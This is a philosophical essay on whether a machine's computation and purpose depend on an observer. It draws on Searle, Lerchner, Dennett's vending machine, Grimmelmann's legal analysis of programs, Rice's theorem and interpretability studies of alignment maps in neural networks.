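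Searle seems to concede most of what the finder of the box needs. She can discover, without being its user, that its parts respond to one another as those of an adding circuit would for every input. It doesn't matter that the same pattern could occur in pigeons. A pendulum and a heartbeat are both periodic, though they are made of different materials, and nobody has to assign their periodicity to them. If Searle reserves the word "computation" for patterns that somebody uses, then computation depends on users by definition, but what she discovered about the box is still true.

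Searle also argues that 0s and 1s don't cause anything beyond what the voltages cause. We could say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, but this wouldn't help us understand hammering. Yet we do say that a screen changed as it did because the computer was running vi rather than another editor. Searle explains this by two facts: we can use the pattern to predict later states from earlier ones, and we know a programmer intended it. The first seems to be enough. Someone who had never heard of programmers could learn vi's pattern by watching the machine and predict what the next key would do.

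Searle is more persuasive about chairs, because saying that something is *for* sitting on goes beyond describing its shape. Similarly, the finder can detect that a circuit adds without detecting that it is *for* adding.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that a program can't produce consciousness just by computing. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though he speaks for himself in the paper. His argument runs roughly as follows:

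1. A physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes its successive physical states to successive abstract states.
2. Abstract states are concepts. A creature forms the concept of red by reducing many experiences of red things to what they have in common, so only creatures with experiences have concepts.
3. Physics provides stable states, such as a transistor that settles at 5 volts, but it doesn't provide a finite alphabet. Someone has to treat 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts as the same symbol.
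4. Computation therefore requires a "mapmaker", an agent who already has experiences and who divides physical states into symbols.
5. Since experience has to come before computation, computation can't be what produces it.

Lerchner thinks an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, whatever program it was running.

Steps 3 and 4 are directly relevant to the question of what programs are for, although the conclusion about consciousness goes well beyond it. If only an agent with experiences can turn voltages into symbols, then every judgement about a program in a machine depends on such an agent.

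Step 3 conflates two things that Lerchner distinguishes. If the next gate in a circuit gives the same output for 2.0 volts as for 2.1 volts, an engineer can discover this with a voltmeter. Lerchner calls the settling into stable states "discretization" and accepts that it is physical. He leaves the mapmaker "alphabetization", the assignment of those states to symbols such as 0 and 1. But once the circuit has sorted the voltages into two groups, this assignment is a convention, like the finder's choice of which voltage to call True.

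He supports his view with the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key, he says, the series could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or noise. One version of the example uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which makes the claim easy to test. The symphony opens with three Gs and an E flat, so the device might produce

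1 volt, 1 volt, 1 volt, 2 volts.

Played backwards, these notes are E flat, G, G, G. To get them from the same voltages, we would have to let 1 volt stand for E flat the first time and for G the second and third times. No key that gives each voltage a single meaning can do this. A key that changes with time could, but that is Putnam's method, which the stricter conditions on mappings exclude. But a share price that stays the same for three readings and then changes fits the voltages as well as Beethoven's notes do.

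So Lerchner's example shows that the voltages don't determine whether they represent notes or prices, but it doesn't show that their structure comes from whoever reads them.

### Replies to Lerchner

*Computation enables action*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, replies that the mapmaker must be part of the brain. If it is a physical process that sorts sensations into concepts, other hardware could presumably run the same process, and nothing in Lerchner's argument shows that the process isn't a computation. The post also objects to Lerchner's comparison of a thinking program to a simulation of photosynthesis, which makes no glucose. A brain's signals can move a hand towards a cup of coffee, and a robot's can close a gripper, so both kinds of information processing have effects in the world. The post quotes Alex Bogdan's criticism that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already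 required experience, which "risks deciding the issue by definition."

Unlike the critical responses, *The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts the whole argument and also proposes three conditions that a mapmaker has to meet.

In his paper, Lerchner answers several objections. One is that an algorithm can group pictures of red things without experiencing red. He replies that the algorithm finds only a dense region in a space of numbers, which isn't a concept. Another is that a robot with cameras and arms would connect its symbols to the world. He replies that the robot still depends on a mapmaker, because an engineer had to calibrate the converter that turns the camera's voltages into numbers. To those who expect consciousness to emerge from complexity, he replies that wetness emerges from the physics of water molecules, whereas a description doesn't gain physical powers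 by getting more complicated.

He also denies putting a little person in the head to read the symbols. In his account, the mapmaker is the whole organism, and its metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without the organism choosing where to divide it.

If metabolism can divide the world into discrete states without anyone choosing, as this last answer concedes, then a physical process can do what physics cannot do according to step 3. Lerchner can still insist that the states count as symbols only if the organism has experiences, but then the argument rests entirely on step 2, which Bogdan thinks settles the matter by definition. The answer about the robot doesn't help either. It explains how the converter came to work as it does, but an identical converter that nobody had calibrated would turn the same voltages into the same numbers.

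Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support Lerchner and trace his main ideas to earlier writers. In 1933 Alfred Korzybski warned against confusing a map with its territory. In 1980 Searle pointed out that a simulated storm does not make anyone wet, and that giving a computer a camera only gives it more symbols. Luciano Floridi held that we can describe any complex system at several levels of abstraction. Bishop and Nasuto note that Floridi was advising on method and left open what systems are really like, while Lerchner draws a conclusion about what exists.

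They also defend Lerchner against accounts like Piccinini's, which treat computation as a property of mechanisms. They argue that if two physically different machines perform the same computation, that computation must be an abstract type that both machines belong to. Stricter conditions on mechanisms narrow the type, but the type "still requires a mapmaker to identify which physical systems fall within" it.

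### From choosing a description to making it true

Identifying the members of any class requires someone to identify them. This is true of triangular rocks, but a rock at the bottom of the sea can be triangular even if no one has ever looked there. Similarly, Bishop and Nasuto's argument shows that someone has to recognise which machines perform a computation, but not that the machines perform it because someone recognises them.

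Astronomers chose the boundaries of the constellation Orion and could have chosen others. Given those boundaries, the star Betelgeuse lies in Orion because of its position in the sky, and an astronomer who says it lies outside is wrong. So even when observers choose a description, its truth may depend on more than their choice.

Whether some descriptions are true depends only on people's attitudes. For example, the bell signals dinner because the family agreed that it would. Anyone who thinks that purposes depend on observers needs to show that a purpose is more like the signal than like the position of Betelgeuse, and pointing out that observers choose their words doesn't show this.

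Bishop and Nasuto think an organism's purposes differ from the signal's. In their view, hunger and pain give an organism's situation a significance that no interpreter assigns, because the organism has to keep itself alive. They mention an experiment in which Nasuto and other researchers connected a mobile robot to a culture of living rat neurones. The neurones received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands to its motors, but Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of independent agency. They conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. The experiment supports this only weakly, since a small culture of neurones may lack agency for many other reasons. Still, if Bishop and Nasuto are right, an organism's goals don't depend on anyone's description of it.

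### A vending machine in Panama

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something or meaning something. A shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about eggs only if somebody uses it that way. A thing with original intentionality would have meaning that doesn't come from anything else. Many philosophers think human thoughts have original intentionality.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates the distinction with a soft-drink machine built to accept US quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and it accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, put it into the same state. We call accepting a slug a mistake, but Dennett points out that nothing in the machine's physics makes it one. The machine could equally be a perfect detector of quarters-or-slugs. Only the shared intentions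 of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter detector.

Then someone installs the machine in Panama, where people pay with quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so an ordinary vending machine can't distinguish the two coins.

| What someone inserts | What the machine does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
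| US quarter | accepts it | correct | a mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | accepts it | a mistake | correct |
| Slug of a suitable size and metal | accepts it | a mistake | a mistake |

Nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett imagines that its counter still shows 1,435,792 coins from its years of American service, and he doesn't think this makes any difference. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama picked the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept the first one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and it begins to detect quarter-balboas only when someone sees that it is useful and puts it to work.

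Here the semantics does contain the intent. We can't translate the American judgement about a quarter into the Panamanian one, because accepting the quarter is correct under the first and a mistake under the second. "Here is a quarter-balboa" is the right meaning for the machine's internal state because the franchise holder wants the machine to collect quarter-balboas, so when we give the state that meaning, we have already said what the machine is for. The rules of C, by contrast, determine what a program computes but not why anyone wanted it.

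But the case doesn't show that an observer can make the machine mean whatever she likes. Dennett says the laws of physics must allow the machine to serve any new purpose reliably. A tourist who believes the machine in Panama is for US quarters is mistaken, and she can find this out by asking the owner. Searle's phrase "agent or observer" covers both the owner and the tourist, but only the owner's intentions affect what the machine is for. If the finder of the box is only an onlooker, the box's purpose may depend on someone else's intentions rather than hers.

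The owner's word may not settle what a thing is for either. Dennett imagines someone who sets out to make a pocket watch and produces something that could be called a useless watch or a superb paperweight. We know what the maker had in mind, but Dennett thinks this is just one more fact about the object's history, which future users may ignore. He suggests we often do better to ignore what people say and look at what a thing does well. That advice works for the paperweight but not for the vending machine, which detects both coins equally well. To say which coin the machine is for, we have to know who chose the machine and why.

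### Whether minds are any different

Jerry Fodor agreed with Dennett about vending machines, and for that reason thought them irrelevant. According to Dennett, Fodor accepted Searle's view that artefacts have only derived intentionality, and said the interesting question is how mental states get their intentionality. Dennett replied that people are in the same position as vending machines.

Dennett asks us to imagine someone who wants to live in the twenty-fifth century. She has herself frozen until 2401 inside a large robot, which has to keep her safe without supervision. It has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots, so it makes its own plans, some of which may go against her interests. If Fodor and Searle are right about artefacts, the robot's plans still have only the meaning they derive from its job of protecting her.

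But Richard Dawkins had described living things as survival machines for their genes, which makes people resemble the robot. Natural selection built us to preserve our genes, although we can pursue goals of our own, even ones that don't help preserve them. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours. It comes from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. The chain of derivation therefore ends in a process that has no intentions.

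Fodor and Searle think there are deeper facts than this about what a person means. Dennett illustrates their view with a man called Jones, who sees a horse. Suppose someone then takes Jones to a planet with schmorses, which look just like horses but belong to another species. Fodor and Searle would say that when Jones sees a schmorse, he either wrongly believes it is a horse or correctly believes it is a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no answer, just as there may be none for a vending machine on its first day in Panama.

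Fodor tried to explain mistakes without appealing to what evolution designed anything to do. Suppose he mistakes a cow for a horse and says "horse". He would not have made this mistake unless the word were already connected with horses, but its connection with horses doesn't depend on his ever mistaking a cow for one. Fodor concludes that "horse" means horse. Dennett objects that this doesn't rule out "horse" meaning "horse or other four-legged animal that looks like one". In that case, Fodor used the word correctly for the cow.

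Searle's objection appeals to experience. When he sees a car coming towards him, specific chemical processes in his brain cause a specific visual experience, and none of this depends on an observer's interpretation. A computer model of vision might print "there is a car coming towards me", but somebody would have to interpret the words. This contrast is convincing about the experience, since it is hard to see how Jones's seeing something could depend on what anyone else says about him. It is less clear that the experience settles whether Jones is thinking of horses or of horses-and-schmorses, because horses and schmorses would look the same to him.

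Fred Dretske held an intermediate view. He told Dennett that an artefact couldn't have original intentionality when it left the factory but could acquire it by learning. Fodor asked what would mark the end of the learning, since the machine could make a mistake only after that. Dennett adds that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give states a meaning within one lifetime, selection should be able to do so over many generations.

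Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues that Dennett's own argument is circular. Natural selection could help explain our intentionality without our intentionality being derived from it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his care. Some philosophers doubt that selection can explain an organism's traits at all, since it only eliminates the organisms that lack them. Even if it can, explaining what something is for in this way requires knowing what kind of thing it is. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed corkscrews for that. To say that Nanay's heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured hearts that pumped, we first have to know that the organ in his chest is a heart.

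We can't identify hearts by their shape, because fish hearts are very different from ours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Nor can we define hearts as organs for pumping, since their function is what we wanted to explain. Descent from earlier hearts looks more promising, but it isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing descends from an amphibian's foreleg without being a foreleg. Nanay argues that if we count only recent ancestors, we can decide how recent they must be only by asking what selection favoured the limb for, so the definition depends on function again.

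The circle may be avoidable, because we don't have to classify the organ first. We can say the eagle's forelimb is for flying if flying is what most recently caused forelimbs like it to persist in its line of descent. This is a claim about what happened to the eagle's ancestors, and it doesn't assume that the eagle's own limb has a function. It is still somewhat vague about how far back to look.

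Dennett accepts this kind of vagueness and draws the stronger conclusion that when the evidence supports two readings of a signal equally well, there is no fact about which is correct. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The frog's eye has made a mistake if its signal means "fly", but not if it means "small dark thing moving", in which case any mistake occurs later in the brain. Dennett also says that all claims about what evolution designed something for depend on treating evolution as if it had reasons.

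This doesn't imply that biologists make such claims true by adopting them. The evolutionary history of frogs may leave open whether the signal means "fly" or "small dark thing moving", and a biologist can then choose whichever description suits her work. But that history rules out "heron", because frogs that snapped when they saw a heron would have left few descendants.

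## Limiting which languages and interpretations are allowed

Someone who asks what a program is for usually knows much more than the finder of the metal box. She may have a file from a Python project and can consult the Python manual. Her question is narrower than asking what an arbitrary pattern or machine is for without knowing anything about it.

| | A program in a documented language | A pattern or machine with nothing given |
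|---|---|---|
| What counts as a symbol | The character set settles this | Open |
| What the symbols mean | The language's rules settle this | Open |
| What it computes | Settled, though perhaps hard to find out | Depends on how we choose symbols and meanings |
| What it should compute | Open, unless there is a specification | Open |
| Why anyone wanted that | Open | Open, and perhaps nobody did |

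If we allow only documented languages, we settle what a program computes. But we still need evidence about people to learn what it should compute or why anyone wanted the result.

### What a community of programmers agrees on

Courts face the narrower question when they have to decide what a program permits. The law professor James Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, imagines a cash machine that pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down a certain six buttons at once. If a program means whatever it does, people who discover the buttons may keep the money. To avoid this conclusion, he distinguishes three kinds of meaning:

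- *Naive functional meaning* is what a program does on a particular computer on a particular occasion.
- *Literal functional meaning* is what it would do on a correctly functioning computer.
- *Ordinary functional meaning* is what it would do if it were also free of bugs, as reasonable people in its programmer's position would expect.

One of his examples is a program that someone writes to draw an octagon. It might look like this:

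```
repeat 8 times:
    draw a line
    turn 135 degrees
```

The pen would have to turn 45 degrees at each corner to draw an octagon, so the program draws an eight-pointed star instead. The star is the program's literal meaning, and the octagon is its ordinary meaning. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory and the pen draws a zigzag, the zigzag is the naive meaning of that run.

Grimmelmann argues that literal and ordinary meaning both depend on the conventions of a technical community. In Python, `2 ** 3` is 8, and even a novice who has never seen `**` will get 8 if she types it in, so the answer doesn't depend on what she thinks. But the expression had no Python meaning in 1917, before the language existed, and anyone can alter a copy of the interpreter so that `**` multiplies and the answer is 6. That answer is wrong in Python only because Python's users have agreed that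 a manual and one widely used interpreter define the language.

Python users agree on a procedure that determines what `2 ** 3` means, rather than agreeing on the meaning of each expression separately. Someone who disagrees can say that a text is really in another language, or try to get the rules changed, but can't truthfully say that `2 ** 3` is 6 in Python. Because the rules do change, a reader sometimes needs to know the version as well as the language. For example, `1_000_000` is an error in Python 3.5.2 but means a million in Python 3.6.1.

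In a reply printed with the essay, the computer scientist Marieke Huisman says that a program's formal semantics already defines its meaning, and that other descriptions have to agree with it. She adds that the semantics may allow more than one result. Suppose x is 0 and two parts of a program run at the same time, one adding 4 to x and the other multiplying x by 4. The final value is 16 if the addition happens first and 4 if the multiplication does. Both results are correct, so a single run isn't enough to determine the program's meaning.

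Her point about formal semantics doesn't conflict with Grimmelmann's claim. A formal semantics determines the results once people accept it, and he is explaining why one semantics rather than another governs a language.

### Which intentions the conventions bring in

To determine a program's literal meaning, we only need an intention about the language. Python's users could agree on what `**` means without thinking about any particular program, as the C committee did with remainders.

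Grimmelmann reproduces a short text that is a valid program in six languages. In at least four of them (C, Perl, the Unix shell and a deliberately awkward language called Brainfuck), it prints the word "hitforum". The word didn't come from the conventions of the four language communities, and those conventions are very unlikely to agree on it by accident. A reader who doesn't know which of the four languages to choose therefore still has good evidence that somebody wanted that output, but doesn't know why.

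Ordinary meaning requires an intention about the program too. The drawing program would be correct if its author had wanted a star, and no programming convention makes 135 a mistake. But if the file is called `draw_octagon`, almost any programmer would say it has a bug. Programmers can use the name as evidence because names conventionally describe what programs do, but that evidence also depends on someone having chosen the name.

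Ordinary meaning is a judgement about what intention people would attribute to the author from the available evidence, so it can be wrong about what he actually intended. If he named the file `draw_octagon` as a joke and always wanted a star, reasonable readers would still expect an octagon.

Grimmelmann thinks the choice between literal and ordinary meaning depends on why we are asking. In *United States v. Morris*, a court convicted Robert Tappan Morris of spreading a worm through flaws in the mail program sendmail and another program. Taken literally, sendmail's code let the worm in, but the court relied on what sendmail was intended to do. Website owners use a file called `robots.txt` to tell search engines which pages to leave out. If an owner types `Dsallow` instead of `Disallow`, Grimmelmann thinks the literal meaning applies and search engines may index the pages, because it would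 be unreasonable to expect their operators to allow for every possible misspelling.

Huisman suggests that programmers should write down their intentions as a contract. A *precondition* states which inputs are legal, and a *postcondition* states what the program guarantees for them. For the greatest-common-divisor program, the precondition might be that the second number isn't 0. The crash on 12 and 0 would then not violate the contract. A reader with the contract doesn't have to guess the specification, but she learns it by reading someone else's intention.

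### Rice's theorem

Even with a fully documented language and a written contract, no general method can determine whether programs meet their contracts. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

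The proof uses Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose that someone has a tool that decides whether any program computes greatest common divisors. Take any program P that needs no input, and write a new program around it:

```
input a, b
run P and ignore its output
output the greatest common divisor of a and b
```

If P halts, the new program then computes greatest common divisors. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything. We could therefore determine whether P halts by applying the tool to the new program. No procedure can do that for every P, so the tool can't exist.

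The same construction works for other properties. We replace the last line with a program that has the property. If programs that never output anything also have the property, we instead use a last line that lacks it and reverse the tool's answers.

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from understanding particular programs. In the program on the slip, every number that divides both a and b also divides the remainder r, and every number that divides both b and r also divides a. Replacing a and b with b and r therefore doesn't change the greatest common divisor. For positive inputs, the remainder gets smaller at each pass, so it eventually reaches 0, and the program then outputs their greatest common divisor.

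The theorem also doesn't cover every question about programs. We can decide whether a program contains the word `mod` by reading it, and whether it stops within a thousand steps on the inputs 48 and 18 by running it. If a machine can handle only finitely many inputs, we could in principle test them all. But two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

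A question can therefore have a definite answer that nobody knows. A few lines of code could search the positive whole numbers for a case in which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and stop at the first one. The rules of the language determine whether this program ever stops, but nobody knew that it wouldn't until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. If the finder can't work out what a program computes, that doesn't show that its meaning depends on the observer.

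### Simplicity as a limit

A box that fell from the sky would come with no manual and no agreed way to read it, so some philosophers have looked for limits on interpretation that don't depend on convention.

Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, defines an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps inputs to the machine to interventions on the system, such as raising the voltage on a wire. As in Chalmers's account, the physical system must also match what the machine would do in other circumstances. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers those with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

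For an ordinary memory cell, the rule "below 2.5 volts is 0 and anything else is 1" works however long the machine runs. Putnam's interpretation of the rock needs a label for every stretch of time. If the run has a thousand steps and its 0s and 1s follow no pattern, the list of labels takes about a thousand bits.

If the run does follow a pattern, Putnam could shorten his list by writing "at step t, use whatever state the automaton would have reached by then" and adding the automaton's rules. This is short if the automaton is simple, but the interpretation now contains the whole automaton. Millhouse's criterion (*Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, 2018) weighs the complexity of an interpretation against that of the machine, so an interpretation about as long as a description of the machine should count for little.

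On this view, implementation comes in degrees. Millhouse considers adding a threshold but doesn't endorse one. David Joslin objected that ordinary computers make even genuine implementations complicated, because they move data around in memory while a program runs. Millhouse thinks Joslin overstates the complexity. One reason to agree is that the computer keeps a record of where it puts the data, so an interpretation can refer to that record instead of listing the locations.

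Simplicity is a better guide when descriptions differ greatly in length than when they differ slightly. The choice of reference machine can change each length by up to a constant, as it did when we measured what an interpreter contributes. We can describe the gate with two voltage ranges as AND or OR in almost the same number of words, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one over the other. Simplicity excludes the rock because Putnam's labels are much longer than an engineer's.

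### Interpretations that do the computing

Even a short interpretation can do all the computation attributed to the system. For example, someone might claim that a waterfall factors large numbers, and offer two ways to read its splashes.

| How she reads the waterfall | Length of her instructions | Time it takes her |
|---|---|---|
| She tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them divides the number | very short | very long |
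| She looks the number up in a complete table of factors | very long | short |

She never needs to look at the water. If the number is the product of two twenty-digit primes, trying every divisor could take 10²⁰ steps, even though the instructions fit on one line. A limit on length would exclude the table but allow the trial divisions, and a limit on time would do the reverse, so we need both limits.

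The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar argument in 2011 about a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Somebody has to translate chess positions into states of the water, and the water's later states into moves. If that person could choose equally good moves about as quickly without the waterfall, the waterfall isn't playing chess.

This test doesn't involve anyone's purpose, and two people who disagree about what a machine is for could both accept it. But it works only for tasks that are much harder than the translation. Anyone who can read the voltages on an AND gate's inputs can work out AND themselves, so the test can't show that the gate contributes anything.

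### Looking for algorithms in neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks have tested such limits on real systems, because they can inspect and change every internal state. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are mostly right, but doesn't show which algorithm, if any, the network follows.

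One simple task is to say whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results.

Researchers use *interchange interventions* to test whether a network follows this algorithm. They run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other.

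| | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | same | different | no |
| Source input | different | same | no |
| Base input with the source's left-pair result | different | different | yes |

The algorithm outputs no for both inputs, but yes after the exchange. If the network also switches to yes when researchers copy the corresponding numbers, this is evidence that those numbers represent the result for the left pair. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such exchanges after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

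Researchers first have to decide which numbers to copy. Let L be 1 if the left pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let R do the same for the right pair. Suppose the network stores them as h₁ = L + R and h₂ = L − R. For the inputs above, we have:

| | L | R | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Source input | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Base input with the source's L | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

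Copying h₁ changes nothing, and copying h₂ changes both L and R. But we can recover L as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and R as (h₁ − h₂)/2, exchange only L, and translate the result back into h₁ and h₂. An *alignment map* is a reversible translation of this kind. It serves as the interpretation, and researchers usually train it to maximize the accuracy.

### Any network and any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that some map then fits any algorithm to any network that meets five assumptions:

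1. There are at most as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. This is true of texts, for example.
2. Different inputs always put each layer into different states.
3. For each layer and each possible answer, some state of that layer would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with some room to spare in every layer.
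5. The network gives the right answers when nobody interferes with it.

The proof shows where the fit comes from. If we number the states that a layer goes through in ordinary runs, the map can translate state n into the pair (n, n), so that each half identifies the whole input. The first half stands for some variable of the algorithm. Copying it from run 3 into run 7 gives (3, 7), which no ordinary run produces, so we are free to choose how the map translates it. We work out what the algorithm would answer with the variable from run 3 and everything else from run 7, find an unused state that makes the network give that answer, and have the map translate (3, 7) into that state.

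The map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to output the result. As in Putnam's proof, someone works out the computation first and then assigns physical states to it. But this proof also covers interventions that swap internal states between runs, so testing what would have happened under them doesn't rule out the map. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the map from limited data.

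They therefore tried to learn such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, their trained network was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, which here can only rotate or reflect the space of a layer's states, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Non-linear maps even reached more than 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

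The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia series on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this. A non-linear map nevertheless achieved 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size.

The results for untrained models are more troubling because the theorem doesn't predict them, since these models violate its fifth assumption. An untrained model preserves information about the names but has no method for choosing the right one, so the method must have come from the map. A map tested on names that weren't in its training data had low accuracy, which suggests that it had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule that the model follows.

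No type of map worked for one algorithm, which copies the first object and works out the rest in one step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough to use the information, since the network does seem to retain the first object.

### What the limit to linear maps achieves

With linear maps, the results follow the network's training much more closely. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect before and after that point, whereas linear maps approached perfection only once the model was fully trained. The linear map is therefore more useful for finding out whether the model has learned anything.

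Allowing only linear maps is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to believe this about the names task but admit they can't formalize their reasons. They also found that linear maps sometimes score higher than the network itself, so even these maps may contribute some of the answer.

Some networks don't store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction in the space of states, and its position in the sequence determines its distance along that direction. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would fail to find variables that the network uses. Strict limits therefore exclude some genuine algorithms, but having no limits would admit all the false ones,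 which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper.

Geiger and his co-authors accept that unrestricted maps are enough for implementation. Someone with the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm prescribes, and the researchers don't think a minimal account of causes can require more. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. If we say that a child follows the algorithm when she compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces, we expect her to cope with pairs of arrows too. A map fitted to shapes and faces alone gives us no reason to expect this. The right limit on maps may therefore depend on which systems and tasks we want to make predictions about.

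Geiger and colleagues add that the maps in the theorem were too hard to learn, even with multi-layer reversible networks. That seems true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. The non-linear maps for the other algorithms were nearly perfect, so we can't rely on practical difficulty to exclude bad interpretations.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also fit algorithms that a network doesn't use. It begins with a thought experiment in which a language model has a direction in its internal states that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, but doesn't connect it to anything later in the model, so the model's behaviour stays the same.

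For example, let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let n be negative if the next verb will be singular and positive if it will be plural. Consider the linear map that takes (g, n) to (g, n − g).

| | g | n | After the map | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −1 | (−1, 0) | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | is |
| "Man" sentence with the first coordinate from "woman" | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | are |

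The exchange makes the model output "the man next to the counter are", as though it used the rule that women take plural verbs. The extra neuron has no effect, but the map connected it to the direction for number, so translating back turns a change in gender into a change in number.

Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear map can always connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations. They also found the nonsensical rule about gender in an ordinary language model, without adding a neuron, by using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

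Their other main experiment concerns a rule that people had taken seriously. To add 27 and 64, a child adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Adding 18 and 11 involves no carrying. If Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, uses a variable for the carried 1, then replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found no such variable using rotations, but they did find one using the slightly more flexible maps.

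The researchers then removed the two-dimensional part of the internal state that the map had used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the model hardly needs that part to add, though the researchers point out that the result isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the same signal could also make the model's answers change by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

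Calling a feature a parasite means claiming that the two directions are causally unrelated, and the researchers don't have a full definition of "causally unrelated". One of their conditions is that a competent model should treat the two things separately, as it should treat gender and number in English. This condition assumes something about what the model ought to do. Removing part of the state and measuring the effect depends much less on such an assumption, so it provides better support when the rule is plausible.

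*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map may connect a detailed model to a simpler one, even after we have settled on both models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing where the detailed model represents each variable.

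### Choosing a restriction that can be defended

Choosing which interpretations to allow can settle the verdict in advance, just as choosing a semantics can. Suppose a researcher is convinced that a model carries the 1 when it adds. She tries rotations and finds nothing, then allows more flexible maps until one works, so her result depends on when she stops.

Someone interpreting a program should therefore choose which class of interpretations to allow before she knows the verdict. She can still search within that class, just as a codebreaker who has settled on one type of cipher may try all its keys. If none works, the codebreaker can move on to a larger class of ciphers, but she should then be less confident in any message she finds, because she has tried more keys. A researcher who trains an alignment map can take a similar precaution by holding back some inputs to test it on, as Sutter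 and colleagues did with the new names.

The restriction also needs a reason that doesn't depend on the verdict about what the program is for. Python's manual meets this requirement because Python's users accept it for every program in the language, including programs whose purpose they don't know or don't like. An engineer can treat 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts as the same value because the next part of the circuit responds to both in the same way. The reason for allowing only linear maps is weaker, but later layers of a network can probably read linear information easily. There is no such reason to choose a reference machine that someone built to make sorting look simple.

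The reason for a restriction may still involve a purpose. A court may prefer ordinary meaning because it wants to discourage people from exploiting bugs, and Python's developers had their own aims when they designed the language. That is fine as long as someone who expected the opposite verdict would have grounds to accept the restriction. For example, a defendant could accept Python's manual before knowing whether it would help him.

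Finally, a statement of the result should include the restriction. "The program prints a million" is false of one version of Python, but "read as Python 3.6.1, it prints a million" is true whichever version the reader uses. Likewise, a researcher can report that, under linear maps and for the inputs she tested, a network carries a variable in its first layer. Someone who allows other maps can then accept her finding and still disagree with her about which limits are best.

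When a language is documented, most of these decisions are public before anyone opens the file, but the finder of the metal box has to make and defend each one herself. She might state in advance that she will consider only the voltages on the wires, only groupings that the next component respects, and only interpretations much shorter than a description of the machine. Even if she then finds an adding circuit, she won't know what it is for, and she can't find out by restricting her interpretations further.
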